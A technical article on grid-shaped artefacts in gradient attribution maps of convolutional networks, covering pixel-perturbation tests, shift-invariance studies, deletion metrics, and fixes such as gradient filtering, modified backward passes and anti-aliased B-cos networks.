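If an attribution map gives one pixel twice the score of its neighbour, brightening that pixel slightly should change the network's output twice as much as brightening the neighbour by the same amount. Anyone who can run the network can check this. If both pixels change the output equally, the difference in the map is an artefact of the attribution method. If the changes match the map's two-to-one ratio, the network itself responds unevenly.

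### Changing pixels phase by phase

Neighbouring pixels differ in content as well as in phase, since one may lie on the dog's ear and the next on the lawn. To vary only the phase, one can keep to a single spot in the photograph and shift the photograph across the grid. If $T_d$ again shifts an image by $d$ pixels, and $e_j$ is an image that is 1 at pixel $j$ and 0 everywhere else, adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ at spot $j$ has the effect

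$$\Delta_j(d) = S\big(T_d(x + \varepsilon e_j)\big) - S(T_d x).$$

As $d$ runs through one period, the spot passes through every phase. Averaging the size of $\Delta_j(d)$ over many spots gives the network's response at each phase. Averaging the map's scores in the same way, at the same spots in the same shifted images, gives the response the map predicts.

With 100 spots, a 2-pixel grid takes 404 runs of the network, because each of the four offsets needs one run on the unchanged image and 100 on changed ones. A 32-pixel grid has 1,024 offsets and takes about 103,000 runs. $S$ should be the class score before the network converts it to a probability, because probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly change. Double-precision arithmetic also helps, because single precision cannot represent changes much smaller than one millionth in a score near 10.

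Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turn this kind of comparison into a single number, the infidelity of a map $\Phi$:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^T \Phi - (S(x) - S(x - I))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is a change to the image and the average runs over a chosen set of changes. Suppose that subtracting 0.1 at either of two neighbouring pixels lowers the output by 0.2 at one and 0.1 at the other. A map with scores 2 and 1 predicts both changes exactly, so its infidelity is 0. A flat map with scores 1.5 and 1.5 predicts 0.15 twice and has an infidelity of 0.0025. In this case, the map with the grid describes the network better.

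The measure depends on the map's scale. Scores of 20 and 10 have the right proportions but a very large error, so a map without natural units, such as a Grad-CAM map, needs rescaling first. Gradient times input and integrated gradients predict the effect of replacing a pixel with its baseline value, not of changing every pixel by the same amount. A test that changes pixels equally therefore requires dividing each of their scores by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

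Yeh and colleagues also prove that, for changes to single pixels, the best possible map approaches the gradient as the changes shrink to zero. A gradient map therefore passes the test with tiny changes unless the software has an error, but its grid may not hold for larger changes. For example, the function $S = \min(1, 2a) + \min(1, b)$ with both pixels at 0 has a gradient of 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Increasing $a$ or $b$ by 0.1 raises $S$ by 0.2 or 0.1 respectively, but increasing either by 1 raises $S$ by 1. The test is therefore worth repeating with several sizes of change, such as 1, 10 and 50 grey levels.

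| Map | Measured response | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven | Even at every size of change | Method artefact |
| Uneven | Uneven in the same proportions | Architectural sensitivity, which the map shows correctly |
| Uneven | Uneven for tiny changes, even for larger ones | Architectural sensitivity that matters only for faint detail |
| Even | Uneven | The map hides a real unevenness |

A useful test for the squares over the dog compares the network's response at two adjacent pixels, one on each side of a block edge. A Grad-CAM map enlarged by copying might give them scores of 0.9 and 0.1. But the receptive fields of the two final units overlap almost completely, so the network's response is very unlikely to differ ninefold between the pixels. If the response is about the same at both, the edge is a method artefact.

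### The checkerboard in ResNets

Kim and colleagues looked for unevenness by averaging gradients over many photographs. They took the central unit of the 7×7 final map, averaged its value over all the feature maps, and computed the gradient $G_{ij}$ of this average at every pixel, again averaging over the three colours. They then set negative values to zero and averaged over $N$ images:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(G^{(n)}_{ij}\big).$$

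The rectifier has to act on each image's gradients before they are averaged, because otherwise positive and negative gradients from different images would cancel. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend processing one image at a time.

The researchers found a checkerboard inside the bell shape of the effective receptive field. In what they call the dead pixel test, they repeated the measurement for the network's output, and the checkerboard was still there. Their pictures show results for ResNeXt-101, a ResNet variant that splits its convolutions into parallel groups. They attribute the pattern to the uneven overlap of odd-sized filters applied with stride 2.

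Two indices measure the unevenness of $R$. The first is the average difference between neighbouring values of $R$, and the second is the average change in that difference:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{2 \cdot 224 \cdot 223} \sum_{i,j} \big(|\partial_i R_{ij}| + |\partial_j R_{ij}|\big), \qquad L_2 = \frac{1}{2 \cdot 224 \cdot 222} \sum_{i,j} \big(|\partial_i^2 R_{ij}| + |\partial_j^2 R_{ij}|\big).$$

Along a single row, the values 2, 1, 2, 1 have a mean absolute first difference of 1 and a mean absolute second difference of 2. For the steady slope 1, 2, 3, 4, these are 1 and 0, so $L_2$ is the better index of a checkerboard. Both indices also rise with leftover noise and fall if all the gradients shrink by the same factor. Comparing phase means as ratios removes this dependence on gradient scale and reduces the effect of noise.

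### Padding the filters to an even width

To remove the checkerboard, Kim and colleagues added a bottom row and a right-hand column of zeros to every strided filter. A 7×7 filter becomes 8×8, a 3×3 becomes 4×4, and by the same rule a 1×1 becomes 2×2. They also enlarged the 3×3 pooling window to an even size. The added zeros don't change what a convolution computes, so the network can keep the weights it learned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a new dataset, can then give the new positions nonzero weights.

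After fine-tuning on Caltech-101, the checkerboard was no longer visible, and both indices were lower in every network tested. Padding to an even width was not enough by itself, because until training changes the weights, each convolution computes the same function as before and puts the same grid into the gradient. The pooling layer has no weights, so enlarging its window evens out the overlap at once.

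Kim and colleagues compared the original and padded networks on two tasks. The first was classifying Caltech-101 photographs. For the second, they coloured a random 8×8 square of each photograph black or red, and the network had to identify the colour. They trained the networks for the second task from scratch and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until test accuracy first exceeded 90%.

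| Network | Caltech-101 accuracy, original | Caltech-101 accuracy, padded | Epochs to learn the square, original | Epochs to learn the square, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 95.28% | 94.07% | 28.2 | 10.2 |
| Wide-ResNet-101-2 | 95.14% | 94.09% | 28.0 | 14.2 |
| ResNeXt-101-32x8d | 95.58% | 94.75% | 21.8 | 8.8 |

The repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.8 to 1.2 points, but the padded networks learned to recognise the square 13 to 18 epochs sooner. The accuracies are averages of three runs, and the epoch counts are averages of five.

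Kim and colleagues suggest that uneven sensitivity helps with ordinary photographs in the same way as dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. It may also make a shifted training image more like a new image to the network, which would make augmentation more useful. For the square, they use a linear model in which a change of $\varepsilon$ at a pixel changes the output by $\varepsilon R_{ij}$. A small change at a strong pixel can then have the same effect as a large change at a weak one, so the network has trouble distinguishing the square's colour from its position.

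### What the repair leaves open

The explanation for the square doesn't fit its size very well. An 8×8 square contains every phase of a 2-, 4- or 8-pixel grid equally often, so its total effect in the linear model is the same wherever it lies. Only unevenness with a longer period could confuse colour with position. Augmentation rescales the images, but this makes little difference. For example, if a grid's strengths alternate between 2 and 1 along a row, the total across a patch 9 pixels wide is either 14 or 13. Changing single pixels would have been a more direct test.

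The padded networks differ from the originals in other ways. In ResNet-101, the wider filters add about 10.7 million weights, roughly a quarter of the original count. More than three quarters of these are in the shortcuts, which can now read every position instead of one in four. Either change could speed up learning even if the checkerboard did no harm. The wider filters also move the centre of the first final unit from pixel 0 to pixel 15.5, which evens out the padding at the image borders. Alsallakh and colleagues had improved ResNet-50 by evening out this padding alone.

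The loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret. The padded networks started from weights trained with the smaller pooling window, so the larger window immediately gave every later layer unfamiliar input. The test set has only about 1,400 photographs, and the largest loss is roughly 17 of them. In the same paper's earlier experiment, with the same stated settings, the unpadded ResNet-101 scored 92.71%, 2.6 points below its score in the table. The loss is probably real, since it appears in all three networks, but it's weak evidence that uneven sensitivity is useful.

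Results from networks trained from scratch suggest the opposite. Zhang's blurs raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 to 0.9 points. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) also improved accuracy with fixed blurs. These have no trainable weights, so added capacity cannot explain the gain. They compared several positions for the blur, because some also widen the receptive field of the next trained filter. The best position was after the trained convolution and just before subsampling. The blurs helped where trained filters are too narrow to smooth the signal themselves, as in the 1×1 shortcuts, and reduced accuracy elsewhere.

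Blurring removes fine detail as well as evening out the phases, so these gains don't measure how much the grid hurts performance either. A cleaner experiment would train all the networks from scratch and add one whose strided layers use 5×5 filters instead of 3×3, and 3×3 instead of 1×1. That network would have even more weights than the padded one, but its filters would still overlap unevenly.

### When a one-pixel shift changes the answer

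Experiments that shift whole images give stronger evidence that phase affects the output. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the worst cases, moving the photograph by one pixel changed the top label almost 30% of the time.

How often the label changes depends heavily on how one shifts the image. For PyTorch's ResNet-50, the label changed 6% of the time when Azulay and Weiss moved a crop within a larger photograph, and 20% when they shrank the photograph and moved it across a black background. For the Keras version, the rates were 14% and 29%. The shifts hardly affected the label for photographs that closely resembled the training images.

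Azulay and Weiss explain this by the network's total stride. Apart from effects at the borders, the output is certain to stay unchanged only if the image shifts by a multiple of the total stride both horizontally and vertically. For a network with a total stride of 60, that is one shift in 3,600. Zhang had measured the same effect inside a VGG network, using shifts that wrap around. Before the first pooling layer, the feature maps moved exactly with the image. After that layer, they did so only for shifts by multiples of 2, and this number doubled at each further pooling layer. A small network that Azulay and Weiss trained without strides was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as its strided counterpart.

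A changed label is only indirect evidence about a grid in an attribution map. Moving a crop brings in new pixels at one edge, and when two classes are nearly tied, a tiny difference is enough to swap them. One test for ResNet-50 is to compare a 16-pixel shift with a 32-pixel shift. The longer shift replaces more of the picture but restores every phase. If the class score is closer to its original value after the 32-pixel shift, the phase is affecting the output.

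Blurring reduces the problem but does not remove it. With Zhang's filters, ResNet-50 gave randomly shifted copies of an image the same label 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more often. Azulay and Weiss show why rectifiers limit the benefit. If a single bright pixel is blurred with (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) and every other value is kept, the result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on the pixel's position. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next layer subtracts 5 before its rectifier, the first row becomes all zeros and the second keeps a 1.

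Newer networks are more stable but still not invariant to shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved crops by one pixel and recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same, both for a random shift and for the most damaging one.

| Network | Label unchanged, random shift | Label unchanged, worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | 97.9% | 94.4% |
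| DINOv2, a large vision transformer | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| AFC, built to be invariant to wrapped shifts | 99.1% | 97.3% |

The networks' internal representations changed more than their labels. Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2's representation to find each photograph's closest match among 1,300 other images from the same class. For 38% of photographs, some one-pixel shift changed the match. Wrapped shifts do not affect AFC at all, so its remaining failures show that new content at the edge matters too.

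*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) used wrapped shifts to isolate the effect of the architecture in a transformer. A small transformer predicted the same label after 83.7% of random whole-pixel shifts, and a redesigned version did so after 99.2%, with practically the same accuracy. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that the problem extends to chatbots that answer questions about pictures. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, leading models of an earlier generation, often changed their answers after shifts of a few pixels.

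### Why insertion and deletion scores do not settle the matter

Insertion and deletion scores also compare a map with the network's output, but they change many pixels at once. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the common version, in which deletion sets pixels to zero in order of attribution and insertion restores them to a blurred copy of the photograph. Each score is the average class score over these changes, so a lower deletion score is better.

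However, the network was not trained on images with holes in them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) reports that blacking out 16×16 patches of ImageNet photographs pushed ResNet-50 towards labels such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", because it had started to classify the pattern of the holes. Its labels changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Removing the patches that LIME had ranked highest changed the labels no faster than removing random ones, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a meaningless one.

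Retraining the network on images with missing patches made its labels much more stable, but the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. Retraining can also teach the network to use the holes themselves as clues to the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task where the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights leaves a hole where the object was, so the retrained network can read the class from the hole's position.

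A map with a fine grid has an advantage in deletion tests. Within any one region, the highest scores of a 2-pixel grid lie at one position in every 2×2 block, so deletion first removes a lattice of separate dots. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that removing scattered pixels lowers the class score unusually fast, whatever they contain. Even random pixels did well at the start of the test. Removing a random selection of the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the score faster than following either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one. A grid could therefore improve a map's deletion score even if the network were equally sensitive at every phase.

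Filling in the missing pixels more naturally may reverse the advantage. Rong and colleagues estimate missing pixels from their neighbours and add some noise. This would restore most of the picture if every missing pixel had intact neighbours, but it would not recover a large missing block. The test would then favour coarse maps over maps with a fine grid.

The choice of filling can matter more than the choice of map. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven attribution methods on a transformer that classifies breast scans. When they filled patches with an extreme dark value, the five class-specific methods had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead made the transformer ignore the patches, the random order scored 0.512 and the best maps scored 0.336. Convolutional networks have no equivalent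 way to ignore part of an image. For this reason, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) runs its evaluation with two kinds of filling, which at least shows whether a ranking depends on the filling.

To study a grid with a deletion test, one can remove the pixels that the map ranks highest, then restore them and remove the same pattern shifted one pixel to the side. The holes in the two masks match in number, shape and edges but lie at different phases of the grid. If the original mask lowers the class score more than its shifted copies do across many photographs, the network is probably more sensitive at the phases the map highlights.

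### A faithful grid and the object

Suppose the phase-by-phase test shows that even-numbered columns affect the "pomeranian" score twice as much as odd-numbered ones, both on the dog and on the lawn. A gradient map that shows this alternating ripple is accurate, because the ripple is a real property of the network. But the same ripple would appear if the dog stood elsewhere or if there were no dog at all, so it isn't evidence of what the network recognised. Evidence about the dog comes from comparing the responses on the face and the lawn at the same phase.

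Kim and colleagues similarly argue that gradient maps show which pixels contribute to the output but are unsuitable for judging how important a pixel is in itself. For some purposes, the contribution is what matters. For example, an attacker who can alter only one pixel would do well to choose one that contributes strongly, whatever part of the picture it shows.

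## Removing the grid and saying what the corrected map explains

An attacker needs the grid pattern in a gradient map, but a radiologist would prefer a map without it. One can remove the pattern by filtering the gradient, changing the backward pass, replacing the strided layers or training a new network without a grid, but the resulting map no longer shows exactly how the original network responds to single pixels.

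### Filtering the gradient

In *Saliency strikes back*, Muzellec and colleagues propose a filter called FORGrad. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, discards all frequencies above a cut-off and transforms the rest back. The attribution method then uses the filtered gradient in place of the original.

To find where the fine detail comes from, they averaged the gradient's spectrum over all directions and measured how steeply it falls towards high frequencies. In a trained ResNet-50, the amount of fine detail jumped at each step that shrinks the feature maps. An untrained copy had similar jumps, and an untrained VGG-16 had slightly more fine detail than a trained one. Training therefore seems to have little effect on the total amount of fine detail. But this averaged spectrum does not show phase, so training could still have moved or reshaped the grid.

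Muzellec and colleagues mainly blame max pooling, because a ResNet-50 with average pooling had much less fine detail. But they had also replaced the network's strided convolutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of taking the maximum. In the Keras version of the network, which they may have used, the max-pooling layers between groups have windows 1 wide and a stride of 2, so these layers take no maximum and just skip three positions in four.

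The VGG-16 comparison isolates the effect of pooling better, because only pooling shrinks the network's feature maps. Average pooling again reduced the fine detail, and so did max pooling with a stride of 1. Max pooling with a stride of 4 was no worse than with a stride of 2. The pooling windows in VGG-16 do not overlap, so much of this detail is probably irregular speckle rather than a fixed grid, though a low-pass filter removes both.

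The cut-off differs between networks and attribution methods. For each combination, Muzellec and colleagues tried a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and kept the one with the highest "faithfulness", which they define as the insertion score minus the deletion score. They then tested it on 1,280 other photographs. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Method | Faithfulness, unfiltered | Faithfulness, filtered |
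|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | not tested |
| RISE | 0.41 | not tested |

The filter adds almost no computing time. A hundred filtered gradient maps took 0.89 seconds, compared with 626 seconds for RISE. The gains were less consistent on other architectures. On ConvNeXt, the filter raised the plain gradient's score from −0.01 to 0.06 but lowered that of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07. On a vision transformer, it raised the plain gradient's score by only 0.01.

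Filtering the gradient before multiplying it by the input raised the map's score to 0.26, while filtering the finished gradient-times-input map raised it only to 0.22. The higher-scoring map is the product of a smooth gradient and a sharp photograph, so any crisp outline in it comes from the photograph.

### Is the removed detail noise?

Testing the cut-off on new photographs guards against overfitting to the first set, but the cut-off may still suit only the score used to choose it. The same filter hardly changed another measure, μFidelity, which compares the attribution of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them. The best cut-off for one measure was not always best for the other.

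Muzellec and colleagues checked whether their score favours smooth maps. Soft blobs at random places scored −0.02 and randomly scattered pixels 0.04, so smoothness alone does not help. Smoothness could still help a map whose high scores already lie on the object, because insertion then restores whole patches of the object instead of scattered dots. In a version of the test that replaced removed pixels with noise, filtering the plain gradient improved only the insertion score, from 0.27 to 0.37, while the deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09.

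A fairer test of the grid's effect would remove only the grid frequencies, which for ResNet-50 are the multiples of 7 cycles across a 224-pixel image. If the score rose about as much as with FORGrad, removing the grid would probably explain FORGrad's improvement. If the score hardly changed, the improvement would come from general smoothing.

The other argument for treating the detail as noise is based on how well the gradient predicts the network's output for a changed image. Linear estimates from heavily filtered gradients were nearly as accurate as those from the full gradient, and more accurate than those from shuffled or random gradients.

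This depends on which changes one tries. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels with gradients of 2 and 1, a flattened gradient of 1.5 and 1.5 gives the wrong effect for a change to either pixel alone, so flattening loses information about single pixels. If both pixels change by the same amount, however, the flattened gradient is exactly right. Kim and colleagues also found that strong and weak pixels stay in the same positions whatever the photograph, which one wouldn't expect of noise.

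Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, also argue that fine detail in gradients reflects something the network does. Their theory links it to abrupt changes in the network's output as its input varies. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how far they had rounded off the corner in the rectifier. They summarised each gradient map by its expected frequency,

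$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega \, P(\omega) \, d\omega,$$

where $P(\omega)$ is the map's power at frequency $\omega$, averaged over all directions. On four image datasets, with ten training runs for each, sharper rectifiers gave gradients with a higher expected frequency. The strides were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference. A low-pass filter therefore removes traces of the rectifiers as well as the grid.

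Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that many smoothing methods explain a substitute function instead of the original network. SmoothGrad, for example, explains the network averaged over noisy inputs. They propose measuring this "explanation gap" as the difference in expected frequency between the original map and the smoothed one. A large gap is a useful warning that smoothing has changed the explanation, but a small gap is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because expected frequency doesn't depend on where the map's highlights are. Moving a map 30 pixels sideways, with the edges wrapping around, leaves its expected frequency unchanged even though the map now highlights the wrong part of the image.

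A filtered gradient does have an exact meaning for the original network. Let $L$ be a symmetric smoothing filter, written as a matrix, and let $e_j$ again be an image that is 1 at pixel $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Then $L e_j$ is a soft spot of light centred on pixel $j$, and

$$(L \nabla S)_j = \sum_i L_{ij} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{S(x + \varepsilon L e_j) - S(x)}{\varepsilon}.$$

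The filtered score at a pixel is the original network's response to a faint, blurred spot centred there. For example, filtering the gradient 2, 1, 2, 1 with (¼, ½, ¼) gives 1.5 everywhere away from the ends, because a spot of that shape has the same effect at each of those positions. The network's gradient still alternates between 2 and 1, but the filtered scores do not show it.

This holds only if the software filters the signed gradient. If it takes absolute values first, positive and negative responses can no longer cancel, and the filter only blurs the image.

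The cut-off sets the size of the spot. Muzellec and colleagues report a best value of 10 cycles per image for gradient times input on ResNet-50. If the filter keeps waves of up to 10 cycles, the spot is about 25 pixels wide. The filter then removes the main waves of the 2-, 4-, 8- and 16-pixel grids but keeps that of a 32-pixel grid, at 7 cycles. But their scale runs up to 224, and an image 224 pixels wide can hold only 112 cycles, so the 10 may be the full width of the retained band, from −5 to 5 cycles. That would remove the 32-pixel grid too. Anyone reusing a published cut-off needs to know which convention it follows.

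### Changing the backward pass

A final filter treats every grid in the same way. Another approach is to remove each grid at the layer where it arises. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, run the backward pass as if every layer had a stride of 1. Before a strided layer passes its values down, they enlarge the incoming array by copying values, until it has the size it would have had without the stride. For an input of width $A$, a filter of width $M$ and $O$ positions of padding on each side, that size is

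$$A' = A + 2O - M + 1.$$

The earlier example had nine pixels, a filter (1, 1, 1) and a stride of 2, and four incoming gradients of 1 produced the row 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. The new rule first expands the four gradients to seven (9 − 3 + 1 = 7). Applying the filter with stride 1 then gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, which is flat away from the ends.

In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt and colleagues average four copies of each strided layer's ordinary gradient, shifted by 0 or 1 positions along each axis. For a stride of 2, this method and copying each value twice both amount to the ordinary backward pass followed by a box blur, apart from the overall scale and the treatment of the edges. This is because copying each value twice is the same as inserting zeros and then adding neighbouring pairs, and the order of two filters makes no difference. A box blur of this width evens out the phases.

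The method of Herdt and colleagues should also move the map, because its shifts of 0 and 1 average to half a position. In ResNet-50, the gradient reaches the end of group 1 through strided layers whose inputs have units 16, 8 and 4 pixels apart. Half of each spacing adds up to 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 pixels, so with PyTorch's convention for shifts, a gradient map there would move 14 pixels right and down. Shifts of −1, 0 and 1 with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ would balance the phases without moving the map.

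For a single linear layer, the blurred gradient is the gradient of a layer that blurs its input first. In a deep network, however, the original forward pass, which has no blur, still determines which rectifiers are active. The corrected map therefore combines the original network's active units with the connections of a network that includes the blur, and in general it is not the gradient of either network.

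Blurring also breaks completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in the output. Suppose a layer computes $2a + b$, with $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and a baseline of zero. The scores should add up to 2. If the backward pass averages the gradients, 2 and 1, to 1.5 each, gradient times input gives 1.5 and 0, so a quarter of the output is missing.

Most of the evidence from Oramas and colleagues is example images, in which the grid is much weaker at the lower layers of the VGG-F network. Their method builds on guided backpropagation, so their maps also tend to highlight edges whatever the weights are. Each map shows what activates one internal filter, chosen because it helps predict the class, and does not explain the class score.

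Oramas and colleagues tested the corrected maps by covering parts of the image with patches, placed mostly where the map was strong, until they had hidden the most relevant 30%. On average, the effect on the network's confidence differed by only 2% between the corrected and uncorrected maps. The correction seems to do little harm by this measure, but patches are too coarse to show whether a 2- or 4-pixel ripple was real.

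They also built an8Flower, a set of artificial images of a flower-like plant in which the colour of one part determines the class. Their maps overlapped with that part better than those of the other methods. Blurring has an advantage here, because filling the gaps between grid points covers more of a petal even if the network barely responds to the pixels in the gaps.

### Replacing the strided layers

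Herdt and colleagues also tried changing the network itself with a "forward hook", which runs each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the results. Because convolution is linear, this is equivalent to first blurring the input with a 2×2 box. The modified network's ordinary gradient has the evenness that the backward method imposes artificially, and one can measure how well the network still classifies.

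Their other replacement is a trained surrogate. It replaces each strided convolution with a 3×3 convolution with stride 1, a bilinear reduction to half the size, and another 3×3 convolution. They trained each surrogate for ten epochs to match the output of the layer it replaces, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Original | Trained surrogate | Forward hook, no training |
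|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.29% | 73.12% | 53.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 76.05% | 73.00% |
| ResNet-50, trained against adversarial attacks | 57.89% | 57.86% | 56.10% |

Adding a blur to ResNet-34 without retraining lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the resulting map explains a considerably worse classifier. Accuracy fell because the network's later layers had never received blurred input. Zhang improved accuracy by training networks with blurs in place, so blurring does not have to reduce it.

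The surrogate can closely match the original's accuracy without having the same gradients. For two neighbouring values $a$ and $b$, the functions $2a + b$ and $1.5a + 1.5b$ give the same output whenever $a = b$, which is roughly true in smooth parts of a photograph. Their gradients, however, are $(2, 1)$ and $(1.5, 1.5)$ respectively. A surrogate can therefore agree with the original on nearly every photograph and still lack its ripple. If it had matched the gradients as well, it would have reproduced the grid.

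Herdt and colleagues rescaled each map and measured its smoothness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring scores. They report it for DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline image instead of derivatives. Averaged over four networks, total variation fell by 10.5% with the surrogate, 13.9% with the averaged backward pass and 17.2% with the forward hook. Total variation also counts the genuine edges in a map, so these modest drops do not mean that most of the grid remained, and phase means would have measured the grid directly.

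| Change to DeepLIFT maps on ImageNet networks | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained surrogate | 2.1% higher | 11.8% higher |
| Averaged backward pass | 0.8% higher | 16.2% higher |
| Forward hook | 7.0% lower | 44.2% higher |

All three changes worsened the deletion score, but the absolute differences were small. The best maps scored about 0.045, so a rise of 11.8% is only 0.005. If the original network relies more on a few strong pixels, as Herdt and colleagues suspect, removing those pixels lowers its output faster, and the worse score is a sign of a real difference between the networks. Scoring each map on both networks would help settle this, because a map that fits the surrogate better than it fits the original network is an explanation of the surrogate.

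These corrections are for maps at hidden layers. Herdt and colleagues left the first strided convolution unchanged, so a map at the pixels could still have a 2-pixel grid. Hidden-layer maps are useful in some applications. In a network that finds tumours on tissue slides, the surrogate's map at an early layer highlighted individual cell nuclei, while the last layer's map covered the whole tumour.

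Herdt and colleagues recommend starting with the averaged backward pass, which needs no training, and building a surrogate only if the maps prove useful. This is sensible for exploration. If a conclusion depends on the map, the surrogate has the advantage that one can test it as a complete network, though it needs training images.

### Building a network without the grid

If nobody has deployed the network yet, its designers can avoid the problem by training one without a grid. The map then explains the very network that people will use. Arya and colleagues did this for chest X-rays with B-cos networks, whose units compute

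$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^T x \; |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. With $B = 2$, the unit's output shrinks when its input points in a different direction from its weights. For a fixed input the cosine is just a number, so the whole network acts as a single matrix, and the contributions in its built-in map add up exactly to the output.

Contributions can sum exactly to the output without measuring how sensitive the output is to each input. For an input of (3, 4) and weights of (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and the contributions are 1.8 and 0. Setting the second input to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the second input lowers the output by 1.2 even though its score is 0.

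Arya and colleagues trace the grid in these maps to aliasing. A convolution with stride $d$ keeps only every $d$-th value. Along one axis, this sampling mixes $d$ copies of the spectrum $V$:

$$V_\downarrow(f) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} V\!\left(f - \frac{k}{d}\right).$$

With a stride of 2, the wave 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 1, 1, which later layers cannot distinguish from uniform brightness. To prevent this, a filter must remove all frequencies above $1/(2d)$ before sampling, where $d$ is the stride.

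The grid can appear even without the forward distortion that the derivation explains. A uniform X-ray has no fine detail to alias, but its map can still have a grid if the phase sums are unequal. The same blur corrects both the distortion and the grid.

Arya and colleagues compared two such filters. One was Zhang's BlurPool. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) points out that a blur of limited width can reduce aliasing but never remove it completely, and proposes setting the unwanted frequencies to zero in the Fourier transform. A hard cut in the spectrum leaves ripples around sharp edges, however. The other filter, ASAP, therefore tapers the spectrum before the cut. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, use the Hamming window for this,

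$$H(n) = \alpha - (1 - \alpha) \cos\left(\frac{2 \pi n}{N}\right), \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{25}{46},$$

where $n$ runs across the $N$ frequencies. On small photographs, their measure of aliasing was 0.26 for max pooling, 0.17 for plain striding and 0 for ASAP. A ResNet-18 with ASAP kept its accuracy on clean images (93.12% against 93.03%) and did better on corrupted ones (78.68% against 76.93%).

An early version of ASAP shifted a test shape slightly to the right after several downsampling steps. Grabinski and colleagues attributed the shift to numerical errors in repeated Fourier transforms and corrected it by alternating the order of the axes. Replacing a network's strided layers could cause a similar shift, so it is worth rechecking the position of its attribution maps.

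Arya and colleagues trained every network 15 times, using three random seeds and five splits of the data. One dataset has X-rays labelled for whether they show pneumonia, and the other covers 14 findings. In both, radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormal areas. The table shows the results for ResNet-50. The overlap is between the boxes and the part of the map above half its maximum, and the last column is the share of positive attribution inside the boxes.

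| Dataset and type of B-cos network | Classification | Overlap with boxes | Attribution inside boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, strided | 80.5% accuracy | 4.7% | 24.1% |
| Pneumonia, BlurPool | 79.2% accuracy | 10.6% | 20.1% |
| Pneumonia, ASAP | 79.9% accuracy | 9.6% | 21.1% |
| 14 findings, strided | 53.5% mean average precision | 2.3% | 9.4% |
| 14 findings, BlurPool | 47.8% mean average precision | 5.4% | 9.0% |
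| 14 findings, ASAP | 47.6% mean average precision | 5.2% | 9.9% |

The overlap doubled, but on the pneumonia images a smaller share of the attribution lay inside the boxes. One would expect both results if the blur mainly filled gaps. Suppose a network uses all 100 pixels of a lesion, and a grid gives 25 of them a score of 1 and the others 0.2. Only 25 pixels pass the threshold of half the maximum, so the overlap is 25%. If all 100 pixels had the same score, the overlap would be 100%, although all the attribution lies inside the lesion in both cases.

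The pattern holds across several training recipes. Arya and colleagues tried six on the pneumonia images, and both filters raised the overlap every time, while the share of attribution inside the boxes fell in five of the six. With another architecture, ConvNeXt-base, the share rose slightly on both datasets. The filters therefore improve localisation as measured by overlap, but only sometimes as measured by the share of attribution inside the boxes.

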